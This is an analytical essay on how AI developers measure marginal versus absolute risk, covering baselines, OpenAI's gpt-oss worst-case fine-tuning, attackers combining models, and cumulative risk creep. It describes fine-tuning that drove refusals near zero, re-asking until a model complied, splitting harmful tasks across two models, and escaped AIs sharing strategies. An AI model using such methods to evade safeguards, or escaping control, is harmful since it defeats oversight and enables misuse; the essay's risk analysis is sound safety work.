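One baseline is people who have no AI at all. Comparing a model with this baseline counts everything AI contributes to an attack, which helps show whether AI as a whole has made the attack more likely. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method in which researchers first use historical frequencies, past incidents and experts to estimate every quantity in an attack scenario as it would be without language models. They then estimate how much the models add. This works less well for an AI system that escapes human control. That can't happen without AI, so the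 marginal risk equals the absolute risk.

Other assessments use a fixed date as the baseline, such as 2023 in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. The baseline stays the same, so a company can compare this year's result with last year's. But testing against it directly gets harder over time, because companies retire their old models and few people still work the way they did in 2023.

A developer can also compare a new model with its previous one. It has full access to both and can run the same tests on each, which makes this the easiest way to notice a sudden jump in ability. British government testers made this comparison in 2024 with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as Williams and colleagues note. But it measures only the change since the previous model, which may already have been dangerous.

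The best open-weight model is a sensible comparison for a developer deciding whether to release its own weights. Once either model's weights are public, anyone can download them and train the refusals away, and nobody can take them back.

A rival's current closed model, which people can use only through the rival's own services, matters most for the narrow argument about relaxing a safeguard. Such a model is hard to measure because, as Williams and colleagues point out, the rival's public documents may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on tests that don't match the developer's own, and outsiders can't see every safeguard. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, which helps.

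The remaining baseline is the model a developer expects a rival to release. Companies have good reason to consider it when they plan, but nobody can test it because it doesn't exist yet.

### One model, five results

Suppose a new model gives a would-be attacker a 7% chance of carrying out a particular attack. The table compares this with the attacker's chances using something else. The figures are invented, and the differences are in percentage points.

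| Baseline | Attacker's chance with it | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools of 2023 | 1% | +6 |
| Developer's own last model | 4% | +3 |
| Best open-weight model | 5% | +2 |
| Rival's current model | 6% | +1 |
| Rival's model expected in six months | 9% | −2 |

The new model's absolute risk is the same in every row, yet its developer could correctly report that it adds six percentage points to an attacker's chances or that it takes two away. Ratios give the developer even more choice, because 7% is seven times the 2023 figure but only about a sixth more than the figure for the rival's current model. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues (2024) recommend expressing an increase in absolute terms, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

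The middle three rows can apply to different attackers. Someone who already uses the rival's model gains one point by switching to the new one. Someone blocked by the rival's filters who uses the open-weight model instead gains two points. Someone who uses only this developer's products gains three. If these groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of attackers, the average gain is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 points. So a developer that reports only the comparison with its strongest rival assumes that every attacker can use that rival's model.

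The 2023 row shows the effect of the whole industry since then. Withdrawing the new model wouldn't remove all six points, because attackers would still have a 6% chance with the rival's current model. Six points therefore overstates this release's effect, but it is the right figure for someone who wants to know how much more exposed people are than in 2023.

### Before AI or after it

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. For the 7% model, the marginal risk is 6 percentage points with a pre-AI baseline and 1 percentage point with a post-AI baseline. A rival's expected model fits neither definition, because it is a modern AI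 system that isn't available yet.

Alaga and Chen found that developers' safety frameworks did not consistently specify which type of baseline they used. A survey in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives an idea of how much this could matter. The forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For the 7% model, Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline would give plus 6. Meta's baseline, which counted other frontier models among existing tools, would give plus 1. Microsoft's baseline, which counted open-weight models, would give plus 2, or plus 1 if its available tools also included closed models.

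The Frontier Model Forum contrasts static historical standards, which a developer sets once and never adjusts, with marginal risk assessments, which measure what a model adds to whatever already exists. Static standards are consistent and clear, but the forum says they could disadvantage a developer whose rivals are less strict, and that developers might not be able to keep to them without industry-wide or international rules. They also ignore changes in the world, some of which have nothing to do with AI. Marginal assessments can account for such changes, but they allow "risk creep", in which many small increases add up, and one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everybody.

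Two of the forum's objections to static standards concern how a developer acts on a measurement. A 2023 baseline measures a model's danger equally well whether rivals are strict or careless, but a developer may find it hard to keep a promise to hold the model back because of the result. It could measure against 2023, publish the result, and argue separately that its rivals' conduct justifies going ahead. Anthropic's rules at the time worked somewhat like this, taking rivals into account only after the fixed baseline had shown that a model needed safeguards. The remaining objection, that the world changes, does concern measurement. If hospitals have become much better at treating a disease since 2023, a comparison based on 2023 conditions will exaggerate the danger of a model that helps people spread it.

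Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which type of baseline they use, become more transparent about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the combined risk from all models by the time it becomes unacceptably high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects comparison with every other available model. It argues that models without sufficient safeguards are already widespread and could cause significant harm, so the comparison would make dangerous models look acceptable.

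### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

When OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it published a detailed comparison with rivals' models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions about the larger version. The absolute question was whether attackers could modify the model until it reached OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks. The marginal question was whether its release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

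Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, played the attacker. Testing the released model alone would have been misleading, because a determined attacker can fine-tune it, meaning train it further. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then did the training themselves:

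1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without weakening its other abilities.
2. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors for it to find.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges from competitions.

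They compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the High threshold.

On the four main biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It generally beat the three open-weight models, though often not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down, and slightly ahead of DeepSeek at finding errors in procedures. On long questions about creating a biological threat, its score was within the margin of error of all three. It clearly beat them only at troubleshooting real laboratory work. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek with a browser.

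In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. None of the models, including o3, could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

The marginal biological risk was roughly zero or slightly negative compared with o3, and slightly positive compared with open models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

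The two comparisons are biased in opposite directions. For biology, the team used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, as an upper limit on what an attacker might get from the public version by tricking it. If real attackers get less than that, the baseline is too high and gpt-oss looks safer than it is. In the comparison with open models, the team fine-tuned only its own model, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with the others and probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead.

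Unlike the percentages in the invented case, the scores also don't measure the chance of a successful attack. Three to five points on a biology test don't mean an equal rise in that chance, and Wallace and colleagues didn't try to convert one into the other. They note that scores leave out things that could matter to an attacker, such as how easy a model is to fine-tune. They also warn that considering only marginal risk could let a series of releases push open models up to the High threshold without any single release making a clear jump.

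### What has changed since

The comparison models soon fell behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of general ability into one index, on which gpt-oss scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that anyone can download, scores 151.6. It was released in April 2026, about a year after o3.

If OpenAI repeated its marginal test now, a model considerably stronger than gpt-oss could pass, because the open models it would be compared with are stronger too. OpenAI's absolute question was whether the model reached the High threshold, which doesn't rise when rivals release stronger models. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually cross that threshold.

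In 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, against closed models. CAISI found it similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cyber ability to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models.

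CAISI also tested safeguards and found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models. A developer needs both kinds of information to make the narrow argument, and here CAISI, which is not a competitor, supplied them. Most current evaluations don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

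### A rival's model that doesn't exist yet

Attackers can't use the rival's model for another six months, so the marginal risk of minus 2 in the last row of the invented case doesn't mean that releasing the new model would make the attack less likely.

| | Next six months | After the rival's release |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's chance if the developer releases its model | 7% | 9% |
| Attacker's chance if it doesn't | 6% | 9% |
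| Difference | +1 | 0 |

The release adds one point for six months and nothing afterwards. It never reduces the risk, unless it somehow changes what the rival does. The forecast is useful for estimating how long the extra risk lasts:

**extra successful attacks = attempts per month × added chance per attempt × months until attackers would have had an equally useful model anyway**

Two attempts a month for six months, each with an extra 0.01 chance of success, give 2 × 0.01 × 6 = 0.12 extra successful attacks, or roughly one chance in eight of an additional successful attack. If the rival releases its model six months late, the figure doubles. If the rival adds filters that cut an attacker's chance of success with its model to 5%, attackers will keep using the developer's model, and the extra risk will last until some other model matches the developer's.

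A company's rival may also be forecasting what its competitors will do. Koessler and colleagues worry that if companies count the risk from competitors' expected systems, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. For example, two companies could each release a model early because each expects the other to, and both forecasts would then come true.

### What a delay is worth

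Open-weight models offer the best evidence on how long attackers would have to wait, since their release dates are public and their safeguards are easy to remove. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the closed frontier in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag for individual releases. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released on November 4, the model matched a closed model that had been public for 64 days. It was still the best open model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1.

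Open-weight models seem to lag further behind the frontier on cyberattacks. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's Barry reported a lag of six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The measured lag also depends on the test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models* found a gap of roughly four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. None of these figures is specific to biology.

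It isn't clear whether the gap between open and closed models is narrowing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete to estimate that open models lag by about 4.4 months. It finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

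Suppose the developer of the 7% model is deciding whether to release its weights, and argues that an equally good open model will appear soon anyway. The best open model today gives attackers a 5% chance of success. If the equally good model is four to seven months away and attackers make two attempts a month, withholding the weights until then still prevents an expected 0.16 to 0.28 successful attacks. Whether that justifies waiting depends on how bad the attack would be and what legitimate users would lose in the meantime.

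Defenders with access to the best closed models can also use the lag to act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. The British institute, AISI, calls this lag a "preparation time". If defenders' work cuts an attacker's chance of success from 7% to 6% by the time the open model arrives, it prevents another 0.24 successful attacks a year for as long as the improvement lasts. A few months probably help more against cyberattacks than against biological attacks, since a company can often fix a software flaw in weeks, while new vaccines and disease surveillance usually take much longer.

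The open model that eventually arrives may also be more useful to attackers than the closed model it matches. AISI found that, on tasks both models solved reliably, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, the older closed model it roughly matched on short cyber tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times. Attackers could afford many more attempts at about a forty-fifth of the price, which makes each month before such a model arrives more valuable.

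## Whether one more developer adds risk or replaces it

The estimates of a delay's value rested on the assumption that attackers lose nothing by going without one developer's model once an equally useful one is available elsewhere. If that is true, each attack with that developer's model replaces an attack with another's, and the developer adds negligible risk.

How far this is true depends on the kind of harm. An attacker can look for the model with the weakest safeguards, but someone who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot didn't seek out bad advice. A model can also escape its developer's control without a malicious user.

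### Misuse

Williams and colleagues give three conditions under which a developer could lower its safeguards to the level of an equally capable rival's without increasing misuse. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The brief rates the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold.

If the first two conditions each fail for some people, those failures add up. Suppose 80% of the people a filter stops know about the rival's model, and 75% of those could get it to work for them. Then only 60% have a real alternative, and the filter still stops the other 40%.

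A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the replacement argument some support. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the refusal hadn't stopped the operation.

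People, rather than another company's model, may have done the planning. The wider effort used the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen, but it also had at least hundreds of staff, and the report broadly followed the plan the user had already drafted. The user came back to ChatGPT for the editing, which let OpenAI see that the campaign had gone ahead.

Some attackers know about less protected models. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began delegating work to AI. Other people don't know which model they are using. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*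 reports that a toolkit advertised on the dark web as custom-made offensive AI actually ran on public models such as Gemini.

Buyers like these may not need to compare safeguards, since a seller who knows which model refuses least can choose it for them. So criminals with a market to buy from probably meet the awareness condition more easily than a loner who wants a biological weapon and has nobody safe to ask.

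Switching also looks easy for many attackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says they can "hop between models" and gives the example of an influence operation that used Claude and involved the same people as one OpenAI had shut down the year before. Williams and colleagues expect switching to be easy in most cases, though moving from a closed model to an open one can require more computing power and technical work.

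Yet some criminals go to great lengths to use one particular model. A Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days was trying to reach an unreleased version of Claude, according to Anthropic. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. That effort makes little sense if a free model would have done as well. Other groups ran their attacks on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, but this is weaker evidence of a preference for Claude, because stolen keys also give a thief free computing and make the attack look like a paying customer's work.

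Tests suggest that free models don't match the leading ones at cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, and found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it trailed the leading models. A filter on one of those models therefore still denies attackers some capability, even if they all know about GLM-5.3 and can run it.

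### Attackers who use two models

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested what an attacker could do by using both a capable model that refused malicious requests and a weaker one that seldom refused. The capable model did the difficult but harmless part of each task, and the weaker model did the easy but harmful part. When the task was to write software containing a deliberate security flaw, one pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone succeeded more than about 3% of the time. Another AI model graded the results and all the models are now old, so the size of the increase matters more than the exact figures.

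Nobody asked the capable model for anything harmful, so its safeguards didn't fail. A developer that tested it alone would have found almost no risk. But adding it when the weaker model was already available raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points. In this experiment, the existence of a poorly protected model made the well-protected one matter far more, contrary to the narrow argument's assumption that a rival's carelessness makes a developer's own model matter less.

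The result doesn't quite settle the third condition, which concerns two equally capable models that both have weak safeguards. If the two were nearly identical, an attacker would probably gain little from having both, because any gain would come from differences in what they do well.

The 2026 paper *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* extends this finding. It reports that a safeguarded frontier model can make an open model more dangerous, even when the attacker then uses only the open model.

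Investigators have also found attackers combining models. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal or small group that broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker used one commercial AI service for most of the planning and tool-building, and a second for help when stuck inside a victim's network. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that an espionage campaign against governments and financial firms used both DeepSeek and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

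OpenAI found that its models refused openly malicious requests from Russian-speaking malware developers. The developers instead asked for harmless-looking pieces of code, which they probably assembled elsewhere.

None of these investigations measured how much a second model added. The attacker in the AWS case mostly got in through weak passwords and exposed login pages, and largely failed against anything harder. OpenAI saw no evidence that its models had given the malware developers abilities they couldn't have gotten from public sources. Hackers evidently think using several models is worth the trouble, but nobody has shown how much more damage it lets them do.

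### Accidents

The replacement argument is much weaker for accidents. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and "AI psychosis", a loose name for delusions that a chatbot brings on or makes worse. The victims are ordinary people using whichever product they happen to have, so the harm grows with the number of people using a risky model.

Suppose a careful firm and its rival each have 10 million users. Every year, one in a million of the careful firm's users comes to serious harm, and five in a million of the rival's do. That makes 10 cases and 50 cases, or 60 in total. If the careful firm lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, it will have 50 cases too, and the total will rise to 100. Nothing offsets the 40 additional cases, because the rival's users are still using the rival's product.

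The broad argument works better here. If the careful firm closed, some of its customers would move to the rival and the rest would give up chatbots. Total accidents would fall from 60 to 50 if nobody moved, stay at 60 if one in five did, and rise to 100 if everybody did. So the firm's presence reduces accidents as long as more than a fifth of its customers would otherwise use the rival's product. That share is much easier to estimate than how the whole industry would have developed without the firm.

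*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a July 2026 proposal for an early warning system, scores how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by one factor for the model's autonomy and another for its reach, meaning the share of users and systems it could affect. Reach is measured relative to the most widely deployed model, so if that model's reach doubled, the score of a smaller company's model would halve, even if just as many people were still using it. The proposal presents this adjustment as an advantage, but for accidents it is a drawback, because a rival's growth doesn't make the smaller company's model any safer for its users.

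### Loss of control

A model could escape its developer's control before the public has used it. The same proposal accounts for this by assigning a minimum reach to any sufficiently powerful model, even one in a sandbox.

Williams and colleagues think total risk is even less likely to stay the same with loss of control than with misuse. They point out that if one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second could double the probability. The actual increase depends on how likely a catastrophe is without the second model.

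In a very dangerous hypothetical case, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building superintelligence. The first superintelligent system determines what happens to everyone. It has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise it prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one.

- With three developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, so the risk of catastrophe is 0.992 × 0.9 = 89.28%.
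- With two, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2² = 96%, so the risk is 0.96 × 0.9 = 86.4%.

The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points of risk, although the risk would be 72% if it were the only developer. It makes a difference only if neither of the others builds anything, which happens 4% of the time.

Now suppose that each of the three developers independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97% with all three and 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% with two. The third developer therefore adds 0.98 percentage points, almost its full 1%.

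The excuse that others would cause the disaster anyway is therefore strongest where the situation is already worst. For independent risks like those in the second case, the rule is:

**risk a developer adds = its own risk × the chance that nobody else causes the catastrophe**

A developer with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe can use its rivals' risk to discount that figure to 0.1% only if those rivals are 90% likely to cause one without it. A company can't consistently say that AI is probably under control and also that its own risk hardly counts because of everyone else's.

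Even with the excuse, the third developer's contribution in the dangerous case is small only by comparison. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, 2.88 points would mean about 230 million expected deaths, against about 78 million for the 0.98 points in the safer case. The 2.88 figure is also based on the generous assumption that a safe first system protects everyone from later ones. If instead each system built has an independent 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 92.2% with two developers and 97.8% with three, so the third adds 5.6 points.

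These results matter for competitor clauses because neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's old one distinguished between a filter against misuse, which a determined attacker might get round by going to a rival, and a safeguard against a model's own behaviour. OpenAI's applies to every category of dangerous ability that its framework tracks, and Anthropic's applied to all its thresholds. Suppose two companies each have a 1% chance of losing control of their models, and one drops a safeguard because the other never had it, raising its own chance to 2%. The chance that at least one company loses control rises from 1.99% to 2.98%, so the rival's lack of the safeguard offsets almost none of the added risk.

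### When developers fail together

Both cases assumed that the developers succeed or fail independently. In practice they use similar methods, so a flaw that ruins one company's safety work could ruin everyone's.

There is some evidence that competing developers' models share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The overlap was greater between models that shared a developer or an underlying architecture. It was also greater between more accurate models, which suggests that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

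*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 study of AI forecasting, compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 means the errors rose and fell in exact proportion. Between human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting errors are very different from losing control of a superintelligence, and some of the correlation may come from questions that were hard for everyone. Still, the three companies' models were much less independent in their errors than human forecasters typically are.

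Suppose about half of each developer's 1% risk comes from a flaw they all share, which has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe however many developers there are. The other half comes from each company's own mistakes. The third developer now adds only 0.49 percentage points, because the shared flaw was already there and only its own mistakes are new. If the whole 1% came from the shared flaw, the third developer would add no risk.

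In the dangerous case, the risk depends on whether the companies' attempts to build superintelligence would succeed or fail together. Whether their safety methods would fail together makes no difference, because only the first system matters. If current methods have an 80% chance of producing superintelligence for every company that tries and otherwise produce it for none, the risk is 72% whether there are one, two or three developers.

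| Situation | Risk with two developers | Risk with three | What the third adds | The three marginal risks added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each 80% likely to build superintelligence, independently | 86.4% | 89.28% | 2.88 points | 8.64 points |
| Either all of them can build it or none can | 72% | 72% | 0 | 0 |
| Independent 1% risks | 1.99% | 2.97% | 0.98 points | 2.94 points |
| 1% risks, about half from a shared flaw | 1.49% | 1.99% | 0.49 points | 1.48 points |
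| 1% risks, all from a shared flaw | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 |

So shared flaws give a developer a second way to argue that it adds little risk, even if it doesn't think disaster is nearly certain. But the argument is awkward for a company that also says it is more careful than its rivals, because to the extent that its systems would fail for the same reasons as theirs, its extra care isn't protecting anyone.

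Shared flaws could also make a catastrophe worse, because several systems might fail at once. Williams and colleagues worry that escaped models could amplify one another's harmful behaviour, or deliberately exchange code and strategies, and become harder to control. The table leaves out this added harm because it counts one escaped system and three as the same event.

### Adding up the marginal risks

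In the first row of the table, each of the three companies could publish an honest report saying that it adds 2.88 points. The three figures come to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the actual 89.28% risk. The other 80.64 points come from outcomes in which at least two of the companies would have built superintelligence, so that no company could have changed the odds by withdrawing alone. A regulator that allowed each company a marginal risk of up to 3 points would approve all three. (Some courts avoid a similar result by holding every contributor liable when each could have avoided blame by pointing to the others.)

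The gap appears because each company measures its own contribution as if it were the last to start. If the three had started one after another, the first would have added 72 points, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88, which add up to the total. Once all three are running, however, the total would fall by only 2.88 points if any one of them left.

The sum of the marginal risks can also be higher than the total risk. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, each model added at least 40 points to what the other could do alone. These contributions sum to at least 80 points, but the pair succeeded only 43% of the time. Marginal risks add up to roughly the total only when the risks are small and separate, as in the table's third row.

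In the dangerous case, companies can achieve much more by leaving together than by leaving alone. One company's withdrawal removes 2.88 points of risk, but two withdrawing at once remove 17.28, six times as much. With independent 1% risks, two companies leaving together remove only about twice as much as one. As the danger grows, a company can do less about it alone and gains more from an agreement with even one rival.

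## Whether small increases can add up to any level of risk

A rule that limits only how much risk each new model adds puts no limit on the total. Suppose a developer may release a model if it adds no more than 0.5 percentage points to the current chance of a catastrophe, which starts at 1%. Four developers each release four models a year, and every model adds the full half point. All 16 pass, and after a year the total is 1 + 16 × 0.5 = 9%. Nobody has broken the rule. In general:

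**total risk = starting risk + number of releases × risk allowed per release**

At the same pace, the total reaches 17% after two years and 49% after six. The Frontier Model Forum warned about this risk creep, which happens because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. By a developer's fourth release of the year, the baseline includes 1.5 percentage points that its own first three releases added. A comparison with rivals is supposed to exclude risks the company can't control, but this one also excludes the risk added by the company's own earlier releases.

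A rule that lets each release raise the total by a tenth of its current level is stricter at first, because the first release may add only 0.1 points. The total is 4.6% after 16 releases, but after 32 it is 21%, higher than under the half-point rule.

So companies can use marginal reasoning to justify any level of risk if they apply it one release at a time. The total risk doesn't have to rise, though. If everyone who would misuse a new model already has an equally useful one, the release adds almost nothing, and so do 16 releases like it. The total can also fall between releases, as companies retire old models, improve their filters or help defenders. But to hold the total at 1% in the example, these measures would have to remove 8 points a year, and the rule doesn't require anyone to take them.

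### Smaller steps and more developers

The first of Krueger's two practical objections to marginal risk is that a developer can split a large increase into small ones. Under the half-point rule, it couldn't release a model that added 4 points, but it could release eight models in a row that each added half a point. A company that releases often for ordinary commercial reasons would get the same result without trying to evade the rule.

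Second, the risk rises faster when more developers add to it. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%, though each company sees only its own 1%.

Krueger mentions that a lone developer could face a limit on how fast it raises risk, but he hasn't seen anyone propose one. Under a limit of half a point per developer per year, a developer would gain nothing by splitting a large release into eight small ones, because together they would count the same as the large one. Four developers could still add a total of 2 points a year, and eight could add 4.

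Anthropic's reporting rules require it to publish a separate analysis between its regular Risk Reports if it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. System cards, the safety documents the company publishes with its new models, count as such analyses, so the comparison can start afresh with each release and a series of small increases can avoid triggering the rule. If only Risk Reports counted, those increases would eventually add up to a significant one. The Risk Reports reduce this problem because each one covers all the company's public models.

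### A sudden fall or a slow rise

Williams and colleagues describe two ways comparison with rivals could erode safety standards, even if companies measured everything perfectly. In the first, one company abandons a safeguard and the others quickly drop theirs to avoid falling behind, so the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. In the second, which they compare to a frog in slowly heating water, many companies make small reductions that each seem justified, and nobody notices how much they add up to. They find both plausible unless a government or some other body intervenes or monitors the total.

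A company that suddenly weakens its safeguards to match a careless rival's will weaken them only to the rival's level. If its filters stop 95 misuse attempts in 100 and the rival's stop 20, it ends up stopping 20. Gradual increases in risk have no such limit, because models keep getting more capable. The five attempts in 100 that a filter misses do more harm when the model can guide someone through a whole attack than when it can explain only one step, so total risk can rise even if every safeguard stays the same.

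The public is also less likely to react quickly to a slow rise in risk, though Williams and colleagues think researchers, campaigners or journalists might still notice the trend, especially after an incident.

Measurement errors make risk rise faster, even when overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. Suppose each of a company's new models would actually add 0.7 points. The company underestimates half of them by 0.3 points and overestimates the other half by 0.3. The models it puts at 0.4 pass the half-point rule, and the models it puts at 1.0 fail. The company therefore releases only the models it underestimated, all of which exceed the limit.

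### Conditions meant to stop the slide

A defender of marginal risk can reply that a well-written competitor clause wouldn't let small increases add up in this way. OpenAI's clause prohibits a meaningful increase in overall risk and, to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the careless rival. If every developer followed the second condition and the rival later restored its safeguards, the others would have to strengthen theirs to stay ahead of it, so the decline in safeguards could be reversed.

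The first condition depends partly on what counts as meaningful, which OpenAI doesn't define, and even more on the starting point OpenAI uses to measure the increase. If the company compares overall risk just before and just after each adjustment, the condition works like the half-point rule, and many permitted adjustments can add up. If it measures every increase from the same fixed date, the condition works like a ceiling. The clause could mean either. It also applies only when OpenAI relaxes a safeguard, so it doesn't limit the risk that a more capable model adds when safeguards stay the same.

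Forbidding even small increases in risk would help less than it seems to, because a company can refuse only the increases it can detect. Once a test has reached its limit, it can miss even large increases in capability. In August, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of automated research because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as Axios reported.

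The promise to stay more protective than a rival fails if companies misjudge one another. Suppose two firms each stop 90 attempts in 100, but each underestimates the other by 10 because it can't see all of the other's safeguards. The first firm thinks its rival stops only 80, so it lowers its own filters to stop 81. The second firm thinks the first now stops only 71, so it goes down to 72. The first then thinks the second stops only 62 and goes down to 63. After six such reductions, the first firm stops 45 and the second stops 36. Each time, the firm lowering its filters sincerely believed it was still the more careful of the two.

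Errors in this direction are likely because companies may be biased towards overrating their own safeguards, as Williams and colleagues warn. OpenAI also promises to share information to support its claim, which would give the second firm a chance to correct the first firm's mistake in public. But the second firm might stay quiet, because correcting the mistake would mean revealing its safeguards, and leaving it uncorrected would give the firm an excuse to relax them.

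### Ceilings, budgets and frozen baselines

A ceiling of 3% on total risk would have stopped the four developers after the fourth release. The table compares this ceiling with other rules, assuming that developers always use their full allowance and that their risks add up.

| Rule | Total after one year, four developers | After two years, four developers | After one year, eight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
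| Each release may add 0.5 points to the current total | 9% | 17% | 17% |
| Each developer may add 0.5 points a year | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Each developer's models together may add 0.5 points to a frozen baseline | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| The total may not exceed 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Only the ceiling holds up against both of Krueger's objections, but it doesn't settle which developers may add the risk it still allows. If the allowance is first come, first served, developers have a reason to hurry, and four hasty releases would use it up and keep out a fifth that might have been safer or more useful.

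The four developers could instead share a risk budget. The ceiling is 2 points above the starting risk, so each developer would get half a point for all its models together. A developer that had used up its share could release a new model only by cutting its risk elsewhere, perhaps by retiring an old model or improving a filter, which would reward safety work. A fifth developer would make the arrangement harder, because the others would have to either give up a fifth of their shares or let the ceiling rise. An open-weight model would also use up part of its developer's share permanently, since nobody can recall it.

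Some risk can't be assigned to any one developer's share. Two models can do far more harm together than either can alone, as in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, so two developers could each appear well within their share of the allowed risk while their models together exceeded the total limit.

A fixed baseline prevents a developer from splitting a large increase in risk into small ones, because the developer compares every model with the same situation. Part of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research works this way. The company asks whether AI is progressing at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly to the research. If progress sped up by 30% every year, a company that compared each year only with the last would never see a doubling. But after three years the rate would be more than double the fixed baseline, since 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 is about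 2.2.

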